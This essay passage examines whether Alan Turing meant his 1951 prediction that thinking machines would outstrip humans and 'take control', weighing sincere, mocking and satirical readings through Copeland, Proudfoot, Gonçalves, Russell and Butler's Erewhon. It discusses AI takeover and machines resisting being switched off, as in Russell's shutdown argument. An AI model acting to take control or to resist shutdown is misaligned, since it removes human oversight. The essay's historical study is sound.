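# Did Alan Turing Mean His Predictions That Machines Would Take Control?

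## What Turing said about machines taking control, and to whom

Alan Turing (1912–1954) was an English mathematician whose work underlies both the theory of computation and Britain's first computers. In 1936 he described an imaginary machine that could follow any finite set of exact instructions. He spent the Second World War at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, working on the German Enigma cipher, and then designed a computer for the National Physical Laboratory. In 1948 he moved to Manchester University, which had one of the first working computers. His job there was partly to plan software, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing*, but he kept pursuing his own interests, including whether a computer could rival the brain. His paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", which the philosophy journal *Mind* published in 1950, introduced the imitation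 game, a test in which a machine tries to pass for a human in typed conversation.

In or around 1951, Turing gave two talks to non-specialists in which he asked what would follow if machines came to think. One was "Can Digital Computers Think?", first broadcast on BBC radio on 15 May 1951, and the other was "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory". Both end with machines overtaking humans in intelligence, and "Heretical Theory" ends with the machines in control. These closing remarks, the takeover passages, total a few hundred words and include several jokes. Interpreters have never agreed on how seriously Turing meant the passages.

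### The May 1951 broadcast

The BBC nearly passed Turing over, according to the philosopher Diane Proudfoot's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* in IEEE Spectrum. Archibald Clow, a producer, met Turing in Manchester in 1950, noticed a hesitation in his speech and advised against using him. Clow also found him reluctant to talk along the lines of the *Mind* paper, and suspected that a poor reception had made him "excessively cautious". Christopher Holme, a senior BBC colleague, disregarded the advice and wanted Turing to have every chance to develop his argument. If Turing was cautious in 1950, he no longer was by May 1951.

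His talk was the third of five in a series called "Automatic Calculating Machines". The speakers, all leading figures in British computing, were Douglas Hartree, Max Newman, Turing, Freddie Williams and Maurice Wilkes, in that order (Jones, 2004, *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*). The talks went out on the Third Programme, the BBC's network for serious music, literature and discussion, where speakers read scripts of about twenty minutes and addressed listeners as equals who did not know the subject. A 1949 estimate put the audience for a typical Third Programme broadcast at around 90,000, which was small by the BBC's standards, and it does not seem to have grown much afterwards. Academics and artists were overrepresented, although a 1949 survey that defined "working class" generously put 35 per cent of listeners in that group.

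Turing did not enjoy the broadcast, or did not expect to. His mother, Sara Turing, recalls in *Broadcasts and Intelligent Machinery* (2012), a chapter of her memoir of him, that she listened to it at his house while he "stoutly refused" to join her. He found the courage to hear the repeat on 3 July.

The BBC recorded all five talks on disc, but none of the discs survives, and there is no known recording of Turing's voice. This makes it harder to tell whether he was joking, because listeners normally judge that by tone and timing. Historians have the transcript that BBC clerks made from the recording, and Turing's own typescript with handwritten changes, which is *AMT/B/5* in the Turing Digital Archive.

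Turing's view differed from those of the other speakers in the series. Since 1946 the British press had been calling the new machines "electronic brains", and most of the people who built them disliked the name. Hartree, opening the series on 5 May, told listeners not to conclude that a computer was thinking for itself. He said it carried out its instructions "literally and blindly and without thinking". He cited Ada Lovelace's remark, made a century earlier about Charles Babbage's planned mechanical computer, the Analytical Engine, that such a machine is limited to tasks its users already know how to set it. Three days later, Newman compared a computer obeying instructions to a train obeying the points on a railway line. But he was less sure than Hartree about Lovelace's remark, because programmers cannot always predict what their own programs will do. Williams talked almost entirely about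 how to store digits. Wilkes, who spoke last, reminded listeners that nobody had yet programmed a machine to play bridge.

In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing said he would not be altogether impartial, and defended the view that it is "not altogether unreasonable to describe digital computers as brains". He argued that a digital computer is universal, meaning that with the right program it can imitate any other calculating machine. If a brain is also a sort of machine, and its behaviour can in principle be predicted by calculation, then a computer with the right program and enough storage will behave like a brain. Turing admitted that people could reasonably challenge these assumptions, that the computer would probably have to be at least a hundred times as large as the one at Manchester, and that nobody knew how to write the program. He was inclined to think that somebody would find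 it. He thought it would probably be possible by the end of the century to program a machine whose typed answers an examiner could hardly tell from a person's.

Turing agreed with Lovelace that a machine does only what we order it to do, but he said we can give orders without understanding what they will lead to.

The takeover passage comes after all this and begins when Turing turns from what he called the rational arguments to the irrational ones. He said that many people oppose the idea of a thinking machine simply because they do not like it, and he could see what was unpleasant about it. If a machine could think, it might think better than we do, "and then where should we be?" Even if people could keep the machines subservient, perhaps by "turning off the power at strategic moments", he said the human species would still feel "greatly humbled".

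Turing then compared the danger from machines with the possibility that pigs or rats might one day supersede us. Hardly anyone would dispute that this could happen in theory, he said, but we have lived with pigs and rats for so long, without their getting much cleverer, that we no longer worry about it and feel that it will not happen for several million years, if at all. He said the "new danger" was "much closer". If it came at all, it would "almost certainly be within the next millennium", which made it "remote but not astronomically remote" and certainly something that could "give us anxiety".

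Turing went on to say that people who speak on this subject usually offer "a grain of comfort" by naming some human characteristic that they say no machine could imitate, such as writing good English, being influenced by sex appeal, or smoking a pipe. He could offer no such comfort, because he believed that "no such bounds can be set". He did hope that nobody would put great effort into giving machines human bodies, which he thought would have something of the unpleasantness of artificial flowers. He ended the talk by saying he believed that trying to build a thinking machine would help us greatly in finding out how we think.

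Turing introduced the danger in this passage while explaining why people dislike the idea of thinking machines, so it is unclear how far he was speaking for himself and how far he was describing other people's feelings. He gave the end of the twentieth century as the date for a machine that could pass for a person in conversation. He allowed up to a thousand years for a machine that surpassed us, and he qualified that prediction with an "if".

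The American mathematician Norbert Wiener also raised an alarm about machines on the radio that spring. *Brains, Tortoises, and Octopuses* (Jones, 2016) describes his Third Programme talk of 30 April 1951, in which he warned that cheap automatic machinery could make a few factory owners rich and leave their former workers without jobs. Wiener was worried about what people would do with the machines, whereas Turing's passage is about the machines themselves. Jones reports nothing like Turing's passage from the other four speakers in the series.

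### The "Heretical Theory" talk

Most of Turing's talk *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* describes how to build a machine that learns. He wanted to question the common belief that "You cannot make a machine to think for you." A schoolmaster who knew nothing of the machine's inner workings would teach it through a typewriter keyboard, with two special keys for pleasure and pain. The machine would keep an indexed record of everything it had said, heard and played. To make a choice, it would look up similar situations and check how its earlier choices had turned out. A tape of random digits would also influence its choices, so its schooling would not completely determine what it became.

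In the last paragraph Turing asked his audience to assume, "for the sake of argument", that such machines were a genuine possibility, and to consider the consequences of constructing them. He said the project would meet great opposition unless religious toleration had come a long way since Galileo. Intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs would also oppose it, though they would probably be mistaken, because they would have plenty to do keeping their intelligence up to the machines' standard. Once "the machine thinking method had started", it would probably not take long "to outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could converse with each other "to sharpen their wits". Most of the later argument is about his next sentence: "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control". Turing added that they would do so in the way mentioned in *Erewhon*,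 Samuel Butler's satirical novel of 1872.

This goes further than the May 1951 broadcast, in which Turing said that machines might surpass and humble us, perhaps while we could still turn them off. Here he predicted that they would take control. The timing is also different, since he gave no date but thought that machines would overtake us quickly once the process began. But he did not call any of this a danger. His "therefore" rests on three claims, that the machines would outstrip us, would not die, and would improve one another by talking. He cited a novel but did not explain how greater intelligence would lead to control.

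Published versions of the passage differ. In the text that the journal *Philosophia Mathematica* printed in 1996, the intellectuals will be busy "trying, say, to keep one's intelligence up to the standard" of the machines. Gonçalves (2023), in *Irony with a Point*, quotes a version from the philosopher Jack Copeland's edition of Turing's papers in which they will also be "trying to understand what the machines were trying to say". More than one typescript exists, which may explain the difference.

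The venue and audience of the talk are much less clear than those of the May 1951 broadcast. Copeland, in his introduction to *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory (c.1951)*, places it on *The '51 Society*, a BBC Home Service programme made in Manchester in which a panel discussed a guest's presentation. The regular panel members included Newman, the philosopher Michael Polanyi and the mathematician Peter Hilton, so if they were present, Turing made his remark about frightened intellectuals to academics. Gonçalves also treats the talk as a broadcast, but Copeland gives no broadcast date.

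Other sources fit poorly with a broadcast of the "Heretical Theory" talk. The cataloguer of the Turing Digital Archive's *AMT/B/4* entered the typescript as a lecture "given to '51 Society' at Manchester", around 1951, and did not mention radio. Andrew Hodges, Turing's biographer, counts two Turing broadcasts in The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook's *The Turing Test, 1950*, the talk of 15 May and a panel discussion of January 1952, and calls this one "another 1951 lecture". Jones leaves it out of his list of BBC broadcasts from 1946 to 1956 for which texts survive, although the list includes Home Service talks and even one broadcast only in the West of England. In his earlier article, Jones wrote that, apart from the 1952 panel, none of the five speakers in the series took part in any further BBC broadcast about computers. Sara Turing calls the May talk her son's first broadcast. If she and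 Jones are both right, the "Heretical Theory" talk was not broadcast either before or after that date.

But the programme certainly existed. Wolfson College, Oxford's catalogue entry for a later edition, *National Superiority and Inferiority*, shows that it was still running in 1958 on the Home Service's North Region. The cataloguer could find no BBC transcript of that edition, and a regional discussion programme with patchy records might well be missing from a historian's list. The society in the archive's description also has the same name and city as the programme. Copeland is therefore probably right about the occasion, but nobody has supplied a date or an audience figure, and it is not known whether Turing gave this talk before or after the May 1951 broadcast.

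Turing died in June 1954 without having published the essay. When *Philosophia Mathematica* reprinted it in 1996, the journal's editors called it a "posthumous essay" that was hard to obtain elsewhere. The script of the May 1951 broadcast was hardly better known, and the published version that Jones cites dates from 1999. Much of the argument about what Turing meant is therefore between people who read his words decades later and never heard him speak.

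### What it would be to mean it

Asking whether Turing meant it combines several questions. He may have thought machines could take control without expecting them to, just as his listeners could accept that rats might supersede them without worrying about it. He may have expected it and not minded. He may have wanted to shock his audience, whatever he believed. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Turing was fairly direct about what was possible, saying in his own voice that he believed no bounds could be set to what machines might imitate. He hedged in both talks about whether machines would take control, with "if it comes at all" in one and "for the sake of argument" in the other. He used the words "danger" and "anxiety" in the May 1951 broadcast, but neither talk contains any proposal for preventing the outcome. The lack of a proposal bears on whether he was making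 a forecast, which is a claim about what will happen, or giving a warning, which adds that the outcome is bad and that people should guard against it.

Four terms recur in the dispute. A remark is *earnest* if the speaker believes it and wants others to believe it, whatever the tone. Someone can grin while warning that a ladder is dangerous and still be earnest. *Irony* is saying something while showing that one does not mean it literally, as when a person looks out at the rain and remarks on the lovely weather. *Satire* is humour that attacks a target to make a serious point, as when an office worker who wants fewer forms circulates a mock form for requesting permission to fill in forms. *Provocation* is saying something to unsettle an audience, whether or not the speaker believes it, as when a dinner guest tells a table of teachers that schools should abolish homework.

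On the sincere reading, Turing thought that machines would probably surpass us and take control, and the jokes were only his way of saying so. Other interpreters think he was being ironic, exaggerating the fear of machines to make fun of it. Gonçalves reads the passages as satire whose real target was intellectuals who put their own power before independent thought, though he also holds that Turing believed in the machines he described. On the last reading, Turing chose the most disturbing version of his view to provoke people into doubting their certainty that no machine could think.

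## The case that it was a sincere forecast

Turing argued for years that machines could learn to think, and anyone who accepts his arguments is already most of the way to the takeover passages. That is the main reason for taking him at his word. Set out in order, the reasoning behind the last paragraph of the "Heretical Theory" talk goes like this:

1. A machine can learn, from a teacher and from its own experience.
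2. No human ability is beyond the reach of such a machine.
3. Machines do not die.
4. Machines can sharpen their wits by talking to one another.
5. So once machines begin to think, they will soon outstrip us.
6. So at some stage they will take control.

Turing's own order was slightly different. He said first that the machines would outstrip us, and then that they would not die and could converse, but the last two remarks make most sense as reasons why the machines would outstrip us.

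### How much of the argument Turing supplied

Turing worked hardest on the claim that a machine can learn. Copeland, in his introduction to *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory (c.1951)*, calls the need for a machine to learn by experience a common theme of Turing's writing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing estimated that a computer would need no more than about a billion binary digits of storage to do well in the imitation game. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at his rate would take fifty years to fill that storage, even if they threw nothing away. To speed this up, he proposed writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it. The experimenter would try one child machine, see how well it learned, and then try another. Evolution works in a similar way, but Turing hoped to go faster, because an experimenter who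 found the cause of a weakness could probably think of a change that would fix it. He had already taught one such machine "a few things", though he admitted that his method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

Turing also thought that a machine could improve itself by observing the results of its own behaviour and modifying its programs "so as to achieve some purpose more effectively". He called this one of the "possibilities of the near future, rather than Utopian dreams". That phrase directly follows his sentence about machines that modify their own programs, though Gonçalves applies it to a long list of human abilities discussed in the same part of the 1950 paper, such as having a sense of humour and falling in love. The passage on self-improvement is the closest the paper comes to explaining how machines might overtake us.

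Turing's case that no human ability is beyond the reach of machines consists mostly of replies to objections, nine of them in the 1950 paper. He suggested that people who say a machine will never do some particular thing are generalising from the machines they have seen, each of which was built for one narrow purpose and had very little storage. Another objection came from mathematical logic and relied partly on Turing's own work. It held that for any given machine, there are questions it will answer wrongly or never answer. Turing replied that nobody had proved human minds to be free of such limits, and that a person who outdid one machine might still be outdone by another. He knew that answering objections did not prove his claim. He told his readers that he had no very convincing positive arguments, and that if he had, he would not have taken such pains over other people's fallacies.

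Turing also said much less about how machines would go from matching human beings to outstripping them. He did have some of the material for an explanation. He wrote in 1950 that the parts of a computer that correspond to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, although he mentioned this only as a margin to cover losses of speed elsewhere. In *Can Digital Computers Think?* he said that imitating a more complicated brain would take a larger computer and a more complicated program, but not a more complicated kind of computer.

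Turing asserted without argument that machines would not die and that they would sharpen each other's wits. The first claim is easy to accept if someone keeps repairing the machines. It matters because a person needs twenty years or more of education, by Turing's 1948 estimate, and most of what they learn is lost when they die. The second claim is more doubtful. It may come from a comparison in his 1950 paper, where he wrote that most human minds are like an atomic pile below the critical size, in which a disturbance from outside soon dies away. An idea presented to such a mind produces, on average, less than one idea in reply. In a small number of minds, a single idea can set off a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be "supercritical" in the same way, but did not answer. By 1951 he may have imagined a group of machines setting off ideas in each other like this, but that is a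 guess, and he had said himself that the comparison was not a convincing argument.

The last step is the weakest, because Turing gave no reason why cleverer machines would end up in charge. He never said that they would want to be, and in 1950 he pointed out that his scheme of rewards and punishments did not presuppose any feelings in the machine. Nor did he say that people would come to depend on the machines or hand power to them, unless he was leaving that to Butler's *Erewhon*. He seems to have assumed that human beings dominate other animals because they are cleverer. His comparison with pigs and rats depends on that assumption, as does his remark in the 1950 paper that if Man were necessarily superior, there would be "no danger of him losing his commanding position". The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the assumption explicit in *If We Succeed* (2022). He argues that our intelligence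 gives us power over the world and over other species, so if we build machines with superhuman intelligence, we will have to find a way to keep power, forever, over things more powerful than we are.

That is a good reason to worry, but it is not enough to show that machines will take control. The most intelligent person in an office often doesn't run it. The machine that Turing proposed to teach in 1950 had no legs and possibly no eyes, so it would have needed a lot of help to take control.

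Turing could have meant his forecast without arguing for every part of it, since people believe many things they could not defend step by step. But he wrote many pages about machines learning, so it is hard to doubt that he meant that part, and his sincerity about machines taking control is much easier to doubt because he wrote only one sentence about it.

### The comfort he would not give

The best evidence that Turing meant the takeover prediction itself is what he said next in the May 1951 broadcast. After telling his listeners that the danger could give them anxiety, he declined to offer the customary "grain of comfort", some human characteristic beyond the reach of any machine. Jones found that speakers in the series repeatedly reassured listeners that the work was not leading towards "electronic brains", and describes Turing as the exception. Ten days earlier, Hartree had told the same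 audience that computers carry out their instructions blindly. If Turing thought the fear was silly, this was the natural moment to say so, but he instead took away his listeners' usual reason for dismissing it.

But the only comfort he refused to offer was that machines had limits. He did not go on to say that people would be unable to control a machine without limits, and a listener might have found good safeguards comforting even against such a machine.

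Turing had explained why he spoke so openly a year earlier, in his 1950 paper. He predicted there that in about fifty years a computer would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator, after five minutes of questions, would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it correctly. He also predicted that by the end of the century people would be able to speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. He then wrote that "no useful purpose is served by concealing these beliefs". He argued that scientists need conjectures as well as established facts, because conjectures suggest useful lines of research, and that conjectures can do no harm as long as they are clearly distinguished from proved facts.

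This remark is only limited evidence for the sincere reading, because the beliefs that Turing declined to conceal were about machines that think, and the 1950 paper contains no prediction that machines will take control. The remark does show his policy for public statements, which was to say what he believed and to label his guesses as guesses. The takeover passage in the "Heretical Theory" talk largely follows that policy. Turing said he was assuming that the machines existed, and he said only that it "seems probable" that they would rapidly overtake us. The claim that he had dropped the policy by 1951, and was telling audiences things he did not believe, needs evidence of the change. His jokes are the obvious candidate, but he had made jokes in the 1950 paper too.

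Some of Turing's contemporaries thought he was serious. In June 1949 he told *The Times* that he saw no reason why a machine should not enter any field of the human intellect and "eventually compete on equal terms". Gonçalves recounts that a Benedictine monk, Dom Illtyd Trethowan, then wrote to the paper, urging "responsible scientists" to dissociate themselves from Turing's programme and wondering how far the country's rulers shared Turing's opinions. Trethowan also mentioned the people in Butler's novel *Erewhon*, who guarded themselves against hostile machines. Turing listed the novel's "Book of the Machines" in the bibliography of his 1950 paper and named the novel again in his "Heretical Theory" talk.

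The evidence from listeners to the broadcast is thinner. Jones could find only one review, by Martin Armstrong in the BBC's weekly magazine *The Listener*. In the passage that Jones quotes, Armstrong took Turing to be in earnest about thinking machines and argued against him, but did not discuss whether they might surpass us. He objected to the word "think", complaining that to say a machine thinks is to define thought as a mechanical process. He disliked the idea for that reason, not out of fear, and attributed the question "where would we be?" to other people who dislike it.

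### How later readers use the sentence

Russell has written more than most people about what would happen if machines became more intelligent than humans. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he wrote that this would be the biggest event in human history and might be the last. The question behind the book is what happens if AI researchers succeed. He got the idea from a David Lodge novel in which a young literary theorist asks a panel of eminent critics what follows if everyone agrees with them.

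In his 2022 essay, Russell complains that AI researchers seldom consider that question, and names Turing as somebody who did. He gives the takeover sentence as Turing's answer without commenting on its tone. His quotation makes the tone hard to detect, because it begins after the joke about intellectuals and their jobs and stops before the reference to *Erewhon*. He also omits the sentence saying that machines would not die and could converse with each other, so "therefore" seems to follow directly from the machines' greater intelligence. Russell describes the occasion as a lecture to a learned society, whereas Copeland places the talk on a radio programme with a discussion panel, where an audience might be readier for a joke.

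Other writers have taken the sentence further out of context. Wladawsky-Berger (2022), summarising Russell's essay on his blog, wrote that Turing had "expressed a similar concern" while answering a question during a lecture. Russell had only meant that Turing answered the general question of what success would bring, and there is no record of anyone in the audience asking it. A commentary from the Association for Progressive Communications (APC) puts Turing alongside Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, whom it describes as urging caution, and shortens "we should have to expect" to "we should expect". This small slip changes the meaning. In the British English of 1951, "we should have to" meant "we would have to", so Turing was stating what would follow if people built the machines, whereas "we should expect" sounds like advice.

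Prospect's *How dangerous is AI?* (2021), whose author had attended the first of Russell's BBC Reith Lectures, quotes Turing less carefully but pays more attention to his tone. It runs together three remarks from his two talks as if they came from one, and connects them with his 1950 paper. But it also says that this was not a new fear, "if indeed fear it was", a doubt that neither Russell nor Wladawsky-Berger raises when quoting the sentence.

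Drew McDermott, an American AI researcher, made the case for taking Turing seriously in 2007, when he wrote that "Turing was his own Mary Shelley". He meant that Turing both proposed the invention and, as Shelley did in *Frankenstein*, imagined what might come of it. Gonçalves, who reports the remark, agrees that Turing thought about the consequences, but finds little in his words of the despair typical of dystopian stories. That seems right, and it counts against the view that Turing was frightened. He could still have meant his predictions, because people can expect something without despairing about it.

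### Alarmed, resigned or content

Turing's sincerity does not show how he felt about machines taking control, though readers who agree that he was in earnest often assume they know. His forecast was a warning only if he was alarmed, believing that the outcome was bad and that people should try to prevent it. He may instead have been resigned to it as bad but unavoidable, or content with it as acceptable or even welcome.

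Two facts help to decide between these. First, Turing proposed no precautions, and he mentioned the power switch only in passing, when he said that we would feel humbled despite having it. Second, he ended the 1950 paper by encouraging further work. "We may hope", he wrote, that machines will eventually compete with men in all purely intellectual fields, and the only difficulty he raised was where to begin. Some people favoured chess, while others wanted to give a machine the best sense organs that money could buy and teach it English. He recommended trying both, and finished by saying that there was plenty to be done.

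Turing ended his broadcast *Can Digital Computers Think?* by recommending the attempt to build a thinking machine, for what it would teach us about our own thinking. This is difficult to reconcile with alarm, especially since he had mentioned the danger only a few sentences earlier. Still, he did use the words "danger" and "anxiety", and someone can worry about an event that may be centuries away while working on its early stages. He could also have become more worried after writing the 1950 paper.

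Turing also had the beginnings of a safeguard but did nothing with them. In the 1950 paper he explained how to build a machine that would obey its teacher by automatically carrying out any order it classed as "well established". He discussed this only as a teaching method, and never suggested using it to keep a clever machine in check. By contrast, Russell, who is alarmed, devotes much of his essay to how to keep control. He proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want, because such machines would have no incentive to stop people from switching them off.

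Turing does not seem to have been resigned to machines taking control, although resignation would explain the lack of precautions. Russell, in *How Not to Destroy the World with AI*, an abstract for a talk, seems to read him as both alarmed and resigned, writing that Turing had good reason for concern but was mistaken in thinking doom unavoidable. But Turing did not mention doom or call the outcome inevitable. He made it depend on people constructing the machines, and he expected great opposition to that, without saying that the opposition would fail. A resigned man would also be unlikely to hope in print for machines that rival us, or to encourage his readers to start building them.

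Contentment fits the two facts best. Turing thought that people like to believe in their own superiority and that this belief needed consolation rather than refutation. Proudfoot, whom Gonçalves quotes, thinks that Turing "seemed almost to welcome" the prospect of a humiliating lesson for the human race. He told his radio audience that we should be pleased when a machine surprises us, as a teacher is pleased when a pupil does something that nobody explicitly taught him. But although he hoped that machines would compete with us, he never welcomed their being in control. And if he was content, he must have been describing other people's feelings when he spoke of danger and anxiety. That is possible, but his use of "us" suggests that he included himself.

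If Turing was sincere, then on this evidence he was most likely content for machines to equal and surpass us and not very curious about what would happen afterwards. In that case, he could have meant the sentence about control without thinking about it for long, which would also explain why he gave so little argument for it.

### Whether modern readers are projecting

People who reject the sincere reading can object that its supporters are reading their own worries into Turing. This seems partly true of Russell, who writes that he believes Turing had in mind a particular future, in which machines take control because people have given them fixed objectives that do not match what is good for humans. Turing mentioned no such thing in either of his 1951 talks. He did say that a teacher would often be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside a learning machine, and that we can give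 a machine orders without knowing what they will lead to. Many people who worry about AI today would find both remarks ominous, but Turing did not describe either as a danger, and he used the second to argue that a machine could be original.

So the objection counts against Russell's account of how machines would take over, and it weakens the case that Turing was alarmed. But it leaves the forecast itself intact, because the words about outstripping our powers and taking control are in Turing's own typescript. People also took the idea seriously before modern AI. In 1965, I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing at Bletchley Park, argued that an "ultraintelligent machine" would bring about an "intelligence explosion" and would be the last invention that anyone need ever make, according to Prospect. Good's argument shows that one of Turing's colleagues could seriously argue for a similar idea,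 though it does not show what Turing believed fourteen years earlier.

A subtler problem is that readers' own views of AI can affect whether they think Turing was sincere. Gonçalves observes that systems such as ChatGPT have made it more realistic to suppose that machines may outstrip us. This makes Turing's prediction look good, but it doesn't show that he meant it, since a person can make a joke that later comes true. Gonçalves also notes that Copeland gave the takeover passages very little consideration in 2004, when AI received much less public attention than it does now. Readers who find the idea of machines taking control absurd will naturally look for signs that Turing was joking, and there are several.

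## The case that he was making fun of the fear

Copeland's edition of Turing's papers, *The Essential Turing* (2004), contains the bluntest dismissal of the takeover passages. At the end of his introduction to the "Heretical Theory" talk, Copeland called Turing's vision of machines outstripping us and taking control "now hackneyed" and noted that the May 1951 broadcast contained more of the same. He added, "No doubt this is comic-strip stuff." Gonçalves stops quoting there and takes Copeland to be suggesting that the remarks were childish comedy.

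But in his next sentence, which begins with "Nevertheless", Copeland wrote that these images reveal Turing's "profound grasp" of what the universal machine could do, at a time when the only computers were minuscule and had been programmed for only the simplest tasks. So he conceded that the images were "comic-strip stuff" before praising what they showed about Turing. The phrase also describes the images, not Turing's state of mind. Comic strips contain earnest adventures with robots as well as jokes, and later writers can make an idea hackneyed by overusing it, even if the first writer meant it seriously. Copeland did not say whether Turing believed that machines would take control.

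Copeland does not seem to have found the question very interesting. His introduction to the talk has four sentences on the takeover and more than two pages on an objection from mathematical logic. In his introduction to the May 1951 broadcast, he leaves the takeover out but praises Turing's "glorious analogy" between programming a computer to behave like a brain and writing a treatise about family life on Mars. In his 2012 biography, which Gonçalves quotes, Copeland summed Turing up in three words, starting with "humour", and called that humour "impish, irreverent, and infectious". Someone with that sense of humour would probably joke about almost anything, including things he believed, so it is little evidence of whether Turing meant this prediction.

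### Proudfoot's gentle mocker

Proudfoot (2015), in *Mocking AI Panic*, argues much more directly that Turing was making fun of people's fear. She describes his response as "gentle mockery", though with "a serious edge". She argues that newspapers had frightened the public about electronic brains and that Turing replied with jokes about pigs, rats and the power switch. In her view he was following Butler, who had ridiculed the opponents of machines in *Erewhon*.

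There was some fear to make fun of. In October 1946 Viscount Mountbatten, who had been an Allied commander in the war, gave a speech about the prospect of an "electronic brain", and newspapers around the world reported it. He said that engineers were designing machines to exercise "choice and judgement", and even to play "a rather mediocre game of chess". Proudfoot's January 2018 post for Oxford University Press's blog, *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence*, collects some of the press's reactions from the years that followed. The press said that the "controlled monster" might become "the monster in control" and reduce people to "degenerate serfs", and that workers would be "moronic button-pushers" serving an "aristocracy of super-minds". When the public first saw a pilot model of the computer Turing had designed, the press found it "pretty nearly as frightening as the atom bomb".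 Some scientists were uneasy too. In 1948 William Grey Walter, a pioneer of cybernetics, said there was "something sinister" about the new "mechanical monsters".

Proudfoot does not name the newspapers these phrases came from or estimate how many articles were like this, so it is hard to know how far the panic spread. She also gives examples of wild optimism, such as Wilkes's prediction that his computer at Cambridge might solve philosophical problems "too complicated for the human mind". In the 2018 post she argues that Turing satirised the optimists as well as the pessimists. Her evidence that he satirised the optimists is his 1949 joke about a machine's sonnets. This evidence is weak, because in the same interview he predicted that machines would compete with the human intellect on equal terms, which is about as optimistic as anything he could have been mocking.

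A bigger problem for Proudfoot is that Turing did not side against the newspapers in the May 1951 broadcast. He began by saying that most scientists probably thought the description of computers as mechanical brains "a mere newspaper stunt". "The man in the street", he said, hears amazing accounts of the machines and can explain them only by supposing that a computer is a sort of brain. Most scientists were "contemptuous of this almost superstitious attitude". Someone who wanted to laugh at popular panic could have joined the scientists. Turing instead argued for a third view, that the scientists were right about how people used computers at the time but wrong about how people could use them. He called the man in the street naive, but his own conclusion was closer to that man's than to the scientists'.

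Proudfoot's own descriptions also fit badly with mockery. She writes that Turing "added to the consternation" and "ended chillingly" by refusing to offer any comfort, which would be odd if he thought the panic was silly. She explains this by saying that his humour carried a serious lesson, which was that humans are not exceptional and are themselves machines. Gonçalves objects that she never asks why Turing would have welcomed a lesson that humiliated humanity, or whether all of humanity was his target. He also thinks she makes too much of the supposed stupidity of the people Turing was answering.

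Her case looks stronger than it is partly because of how she arranges the quotations. In the 2015 article she reports that the media protested when Turing made his prediction in *The Times*, then introduces the sentence about pigs and rats with "But Turing said drily". He made the prediction in June 1949 and did not mention pigs and rats until May 1951, so the remark was hardly a reply to the protests. She also takes the phrase "within the next millennium" from the broadcast and joins it, with the words "And then", to the sentence about machines taking control. This makes the takeover seem comfortably distant, but that sentence comes from a different talk, in which Turing gave no date.

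Proudfoot could have found better evidence in the 1950 paper, where Turing did make fun of the fear. He gave the name "Heads in the Sand" to the objection that the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful, so we should hope and believe that they cannot think. He wrote that people who felt that way should perhaps seek consolation in "the transmigration of souls".

That is open mockery of frightened people, but it mocks them for an error in reasoning. They believed that something was impossible because they would hate it to happen. The irrational arguments Turing described in the May 1951 broadcast contain the same error. He could laugh at it whether or not he expected machines to take control. An astronomer might laugh at people who refuse to believe in a comet because a collision would be unpleasant, and still track the comet carefully. Proudfoot's reading rules out a sincere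 forecast only if Turing thought the danger itself was laughable.

### The pig and the rat

Turing's comparison with pigs and rats is the most promising evidence that he was making fun of the fear. If it is a joke about the danger, he was telling his listeners that being afraid of machines is like being afraid of pigs. His choice of animals fits this reading. Apes would have been the obvious example if he only wanted a clever animal, but he chose one that people eat and another that they poison. Turing was known for such comparisons, and Copeland reports that Newman, writing in the *Manchester Guardian* a few days after Turing's death, recalled the "comical but brilliantly apt analogies" with which he explained his ideas.

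The comparison is apt as well as comical, because Turing used it to make an argument. He said that nobody worries about rats, but that the danger from machines was "much closer". To show that the fear was silly, he would have had to say that nobody should worry about machines either. We don't worry about rats because they have not progressed, whereas machines were improving quickly. Proudfoot quotes the sentence about pigs and rats in both of her pieces, and both times she stops before he draws this contrast. Her 2015 article does include his estimate of the timing, but several paragraphs before the joke rather than as a response to it.

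Turing may still have been teasing his listeners for calmly accepting one theoretical danger while making a fuss about another. If so, he immediately gave them a good reason to treat the two differently, by telling them that the second danger was nearer.

The argument is that humans happen to be supreme but did not have to be, and may not remain so. Anyone who agrees that another animal could in theory supersede us has accepted that nothing guarantees our position, and so cannot dismiss the danger from machines on principle. The remaining questions are how intelligent machines could become, and how soon. Turing made the same comparison in a sober report of 1948, in which the rival was "some other animal species". The argument therefore came first, and he added the pig and the rat later to entertain a radio audience.

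He had used an animal in much the same way in the 1950 paper, when he answered the objection that only humans have souls and only beings with souls can think. Turing suggested that God could give a soul to an elephant, perhaps after a mutation had improved its brain to suit the soul. He then said that the same argument applied to machines. The elephant is funny, but it also supports the argument, because a reader who accepts that an elephant could have a soul has less reason to rule out a machine.

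Gonçalves (2024), in *Passed the Turing Test*, writes that Turing "half-seriously" counted machines among the species. Computers are not a biological species, but the comparison with pigs and rats depends only on the claim that something else could become more intelligent than we are.

Turing may have taken the contrast between slow animals and fast machines from Butler. In the "Book of the Machines", part of *Erewhon*, a writer asks his readers to consider how far machines have advanced in a few hundred years, and to "note how slowly the animal and vegetable kingdoms are advancing". The humiliation may come from Butler too. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper, Butler promised considerations that might "humble our pride". He later expanded the letter into the "Book of the Machines". Turing knew the novel, but there is no sign that he knew the letter.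 If Turing took the pigs and rats from Butler, it matters what Butler was joking about.

### What Butler was making fun of

Erewhon is an imaginary country whose people have given up most of their machines. The novel's narrator, a young traveller, learns that a professor there once wrote a book proving that machines would supplant the human race, and persuaded the nation to destroy them. Three chapters of the novel consist mostly of extracts from this book. Butler has the narrator say that he translated them himself and that the technical terms probably led him into many errors. So the prediction that machines will dominate us comes from the professor, who is separated from Butler by two layers of fiction.

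The professor begins with the early Earth, a hot ball on which nothing lived. Anyone who saw it then would have thought conscious beings could never develop there, but they did. He concludes that a new kind of mind could arise from machines in the same way. He sees "no security" in machines having little consciousness now, because a mollusc does not have much either.

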